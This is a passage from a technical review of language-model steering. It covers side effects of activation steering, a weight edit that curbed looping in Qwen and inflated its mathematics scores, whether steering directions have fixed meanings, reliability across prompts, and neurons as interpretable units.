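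The test format could also explain some of the contrast between skills and social behaviours. The reasoning tests were multiple-choice, while GPT-4o judged sycophancy from written replies, which steering can disrupt more easily. Each social behaviour was tested with only 110 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do.

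Siu and colleagues reduced many of the side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts they were targeting. Steering usually remained almost as effective. But the method avoids side effects by leaving other prompts unsteered, so it doesn't help when one reply needs both the new behaviour and the skill, such as a warm answer to a mathematics question.

The comparison covers only changes to activations. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, before general capabilities decline, contrastive weight steering often changes behaviour more than activation steering does.

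### When changing a behaviour raises the score

In November 2026, a change to a model's behaviour made it look much better at mathematics. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without training it. When Qwen reasons at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights to suppress this looping. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, lists the results:

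| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, Astra subtracted a single looping direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total. The edit is a form of steering, because each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Together the neurons add $\sum_j a_jw_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its output vector.

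Replacing $w_j$ with $w_j-c_jv$, where $v$ is the looping direction and $c_j$ sets the size of the change, alters the layer's output by

$$-\Big(\sum_j c_ja_j\Big)v$$

The edit pushes the activation away from $v$ by an amount that depends on how active the neurons are. If $c_j=0.5$ for two neurons with activations of 4 and 2, the edit adds $-3v$. When both neurons are inactive, it changes nothing. Ordinary steering pushes by the same amount at every token.

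Barry found that an ordinary steering vector could do the same job as the weight edit. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, made this equivalence explicit and used it to improve the edit by training a vector that sets the edit's strength at each token. They also found that Astra had built its direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This worked much better than using Qwen's real replies, perhaps because the synthetic pairs differed in little besides the repetition.

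Qwen probably didn't become better at mathematics. Before the edit, only 7% of its answers finished within the token limit, so its score could hardly have been much higher than 7%, however many problems it could solve. After the edit, 67% finished. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test of the unedited model with long reasoning switched off, which is its default setting. In that test, it scored 44–52% with the same token limit, about as well as the edited model did with long reasoning.

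Gemma 3 270M is a useful control because it rarely loops. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra could raise its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Maier also notes that Astra had only one run at each limit on testing. With 25 forward passes instead of 50, its edit raised Qwen's score only to 14.1%, so Astra may not find such a good edit every time.

The number of unfinished answers shows that $v$ mainly controls a behaviour. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily have labelled it a mathematics direction, because pushing away from it raised two mathematics scores severalfold.

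The edit might even have made Qwen slightly worse at mathematics. The gain from finishing more answers is so large that it would hide a small loss of ability. Comparing the two versions with long reasoning switched off would be a better test, because looping would then have little effect on either score.

Behaviour can also hide a skill that a model still has. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods lowered the models' scores but seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

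## Do directions have fixed meanings?

Calling a vector "the warmth direction" implies that adding more of it makes a model warmer, whether the model is writing a complaint or a greeting. If that is wrong, two attributes that a developer can change independently at one strength, or on one set of prompts, may affect each other at other strengths or on other prompts. The experiments in this section provide evidence mostly about whether attributes can change independently, and much less about the angles between directions.

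### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested two assumptions that often accompany that hypothesis. One is that a vector's length represents intensity, so a longer warmth vector means more warmth. The other is that adding two vectors combines the features they represent.

In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single direction $v$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, such that adding $\alpha_iv$ to the activations made the model perform task $i$ and none of the other three. One task was to give replies that another language model would judge negative. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steered for a different task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. He used common language models and common steering goals, not networks designed to produce the effect.

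He found the vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to make the desired replies more likely. The objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Such a penalty normally limits unnecessary changes to the model's behaviour.

A few neurons can produce both effects. Let $s$ be the activation's score along $v$. Suppose one neuron has activation $\max(0,s-2)$ and adds that amount along a direction for gloomy replies. A second has activation $\max(0,s-5)$, adds that amount along a direction for French replies, and subtracts four times that amount along the gloomy direction. At $s=3$, the gloomy score is 1 and the French score is 0. At $s=6$, the gloomy score is $4-4=0$ and the French score is 1.

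For the second effect, let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts of two perpendicular vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and suppose three neurons compute

$$\max(0,x-y),\qquad\max(0,y-x),\qquad\max(0,x+y-1)$$

Adding $v_1$ activates only the first neuron, adding $v_2$ activates only the second, and adding both activates only the third. The two vectors have zero overlap and neither triggers the other's task by itself, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have no reason to suspect that they interact.

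### Angle and length

Steering strength is less simple than a single number suggests, because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If $\hat h$ is the activation scaled to length 1 and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it, any result of steering along $u$ has the form

$$h'=r(\cos\theta\,\hat h+\sin\theta\,u)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation and $r$ is the new length. Adding $\alpha u$ fixes both at once, and the same $\alpha$ rotates a short activation further than a long one:

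| Strength $\alpha$ | Rotation of an activation of length 10 | Rotation of an activation of length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27° | 14° |
| 10 | 45° | 27° |
| 20 | 63° | 45° |
| 40 | 76° | 63° |

Most models rescale the activation before each layer uses it, so the next layer's output depends mainly on the activation's angle. Its length still affects how much later layers can change that angle. Suppose a later layer adds an update of length 5 at a right angle to the activation. This turns an activation of length 10 by 27°, but one of length 40 by only 7°, so strong steering that lengthens the activation weakens the effect of later layers. Rotating the activation without lengthening it avoids this, but shrinks the part that represents everything else. After a 63° rotation of an activation of length 10, that part has a length of only 4.5.

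This helps explain Hewitt's first result. After rescaling, adding $v$ at four strengths gives the next layer activations in four different directions, spaced along an arc from the original activation towards $v$. But the result still doesn't fit the idea that strength controls the intensity of one property. Each step along the arc moves closer to $v$, so if $v$ stood for one property, each step should produce more of that property instead of a new task.

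### Are optimised vectors a fair test?

One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors with gradient descent, which can adjust 4,096 numbers in a model of width 4,096 and may find rare combinations that ordinary text never produces. Most of the directions in the earlier sections are differences of means, which nobody optimised to have several meanings.

Hewitt sees no reason to regard a difference of means as more natural than a vector trained by gradient descent. He argues that an average of activations in a very large space is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction is important to define naturalness in a way that avoids his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

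A study of 950 concepts gives his side some support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break an activation into a few directions, called features, from a large set. If a steering vector for a concept represents that concept, its decomposition should include the matching feature. With four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. So vectors that no one designed as counterexamples may also fail to match the model's own features. But the autoencoder is only a trained approximation, and a concept may be spread over several features or carry the wrong label, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the problem is in the steering vector or the autoencoder.

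The objection is right about frequency, because Hewitt's result shows that vectors with several meanings exist, but not how often a difference of means behaves like one. The usual problem with difference-of-means vectors at high strength is that the output deteriorates, as when Nadaf's persona direction caused incoherent replies. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian used steering to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, but high strengths consistently caused repetition and invented facts. Invented facts go beyond garbled text, because a developer who increased "readability" could get a fluent but false summary.

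The objection does not justify the common inference that a vector represents a behaviour if adding it produces that behaviour. Adding Hewitt's vector can make the model perform any of four tasks, depending on the strength, so a researcher who tried only one strength would give it one of four incompatible names. Developers also cannot assume that two vectors tested separately will keep their effects when added together.

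### The same vector on different prompts

A direction's effect can also vary between prompts at constant strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of one vector varied widely between inputs and sometimes reversed, so that steering towards a behaviour made it less likely.

A purely linear model could not produce this reversal. If the preference for one answer over another were $g\cdot h$ with a fixed $g$, adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ would change the preference by $\alpha\,g\cdot w$ on every prompt. Converting scores to probabilities can alter the size of this change but not its sign. A reversal therefore means that $g$ depends on the prompt, because later layers process the added vector differently in different prompts.

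Braun looked for signs in the training data that a vector would be unreliable. He used 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality, and steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with differences of means. Two properties predicted success:

- agreement, which is the cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the resulting steering vector;
- separation, which is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along that vector.

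Neither property is visible in the vector alone. The differences $(1,0.2)$ and $(1,-0.2)$ average to $(1,0)$, and so do $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with the average in the first pair but 0.32 in the second, because the second pair lies mostly along the second axis, where the two differences cancel.

Braun's explanation is that a single vector is too restrictive for steering behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter version of this research, makes the more cautious claim that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. The correlations fit both accounts. Agreement and separation would also be low if a small, older model barely represented the behaviour, or if the questions in one set tested several behaviours under one name. Formality,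 for example, might involve vocabulary in one reply and sentence structure in another, so low agreement could mean that the label covers two styles.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction has the same meaning when a model describes itself as when it makes decisions. They added the same vector at the same strength in both situations, and compared nine ways of extracting the vector in four models, using two questionnaires and two risk-taking tasks. The directions that affected what the models reported about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that affected what they did. This fits the gap that Liu and colleagues found between models' questionnaire answers and their choices.

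The result is also consistent with a direction whose meaning is fixed. A vector could mean "describes itself as bold" in both situations and have no effect on a gamble. "Risk-taking" would then be too broad a name for it. Either way, a developer may find that a direction identified through interviews doesn't control the behaviour.

### How a prompt changes the activations

Prompts offer a comparison with steering that doesn't depend on how anyone constructed a vector. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied what kind of transformation turns the activations under one prompt into those under another. One of their datasets contains 1,440 short passages, with the same content written in formal, casual, poetic, technical, journalistic and archaic styles. A model reads each passage once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with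 "What writing style is this in?"

For each layer, they fitted five kinds of map from the first set of activations to the second:

- a translation, which adds the same vector to every activation, as ordinary steering does;
- a rotation or reflection with one scaling factor;
- a rotation or reflection with a separate scaling factor for each coordinate;
- an affine map, which multiplies the activation by any matrix and adds a vector;
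- a nonlinear map, in the form of a small neural network.

They tested each map on passages that weren't used to fit it. They then gave a model the first question, put the mapped activation into one layer at the last token of the prompt, and checked whether the model answered the second question.

Across six models and six datasets of text or images, translation explained the largest share of the change. Affine maps added the next largest, and nonlinear maps added little more. Translation was less successful at reproducing the change in behaviour. It moved the answers towards the second question, but each more flexible map moved them further, and affine maps were the simplest to come close to reproducing how the second prompt grouped the texts.

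Part of that last result is true by definition. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, and rotation with uniform scaling leaves the order of those distances unchanged. In the first section's toy example, the nearest neighbour of the warm arithmetic reply at $(4,1)$ is the curt arithmetic reply at $(4,-1)$, and no translation can change that. But if the second coordinate is stretched by ten, the curt reply is 20 away and the warm geography reply, at a distance of 8, becomes the nearest.

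Coordinate-wise scaling can regroup texts in this way, but it still did worse than affine maps. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that mixing between dimensions is important, but the mixing may be quite simple. In their scheme, stretching activations along a diagonal such as $(0.6,0.8)$ requires a general affine map, because the diagonal doesn't lie along either coordinate axis. Stretching a few such directions could therefore account for the advantage of affine maps.

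An affine map makes the steering vector depend linearly on the activation, as does the token-by-token adjustment that gave DRESS most of its advantage. Both results suggest that one fixed vector is often too simple for style, and that a linear rule based on the activation does much better.

This evidence is a limited test of separability. The prompts have the model recognise a style, and it may use other directions when it writes in one. In late layers, the last token's activation may also contain the answer the model is about to give, so a flexible map can learn to identify the style and output its name without reproducing the prompt's effect. The proportions also differed between models. For the switch from topic to style, the older OPT-2.7B relied much more on rotation and scaling than it did in the other text datasets.

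### Would neurons be better units?

If a direction's meaning depends partly on how a researcher estimates it, an obvious alternative is to use the model's own neurons, since each has a fixed output vector. Interpretability researchers had largely moved away from neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. The vectors that neurons write also kept roughly the same meaning across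 most layers.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached a similar view of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Most of its neurons had either one function or one that was overwhelmingly important, though some had several important ones. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

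The main benefit of using neurons to study separability would be a better starting point. A neuron's output vector comes from the model, so the objection about naturalness doesn't apply, and the neuron's activation shows the contexts in which the model uses that vector. Shone and Dunlap also report that selected neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Neurons with single meanings would not be enough to make style and behaviour separate. Promoting "John" is much simpler than deciding whether to give way to a user, which probably involves many neurons. The neurons' output vectors also have to share the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the stream, but not the neurons, to compress extra features into nearly perpendicular directions. One neuron for apologetic wording and another for refusal could each have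 a single meaning and still write along overlapping directions. Steering with a neuron's vector far beyond its normal range raises the same problem as any other strong steering.

### Independence at the strengths in use

Directions remain useful as local summaries. Let $f$ be a score for some behaviour, such as the preference for refusing. If $f$ changes smoothly, then for modest strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along two directions $u$ and $v$,

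$$f(h+\alpha u+\beta v)\approx f(h)+\alpha\,g\cdot u+\beta\,g\cdot v+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2u^\top Hu+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2v^\top Hv+\alpha\beta\,u^\top Hv$$

Here $g$ is the slope of $f$ at $h$, and the matrix $H$ describes how that slope changes nearby. When the strengths are small, the terms with $g$ dominate and the directions behave as the linear picture predicts. But $g$ and $H$ both depend on $h$, so the same steering can have different effects on different prompts.

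The last term is the interaction between the two directions, and it can be nonzero even when $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal. It also grows faster than the linear effects. If each direction changes refusals by 4 points on its own and the interaction adds 1, tripling both strengths raises the linear effects to 12 points each and the interaction to 9. At the strengths in Hewitt's experiments, the approximation no longer holds.

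A developer can measure the interaction between two vectors at the strengths they intend to use by recording the score with neither vector, with each alone, and with both. The interaction is the sum of the "neither" and "both" scores minus the sum of the two single-vector scores, and it is zero if the effects simply add. The effects of Feng and colleagues' nervous and inventive vectors on carelessness passed this test at moderate strength. The score for the third task in Hewitt's second experiment would fail it badly.

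A company that wants to release a warmer model would therefore need to measure refusals at the strength of warmth it plans to use, with any other planned steering applied. It would also need to vary the prompts, because Wang, Zou and Wu would have missed most of the change in refusals if they had tested only plainly worded requests.
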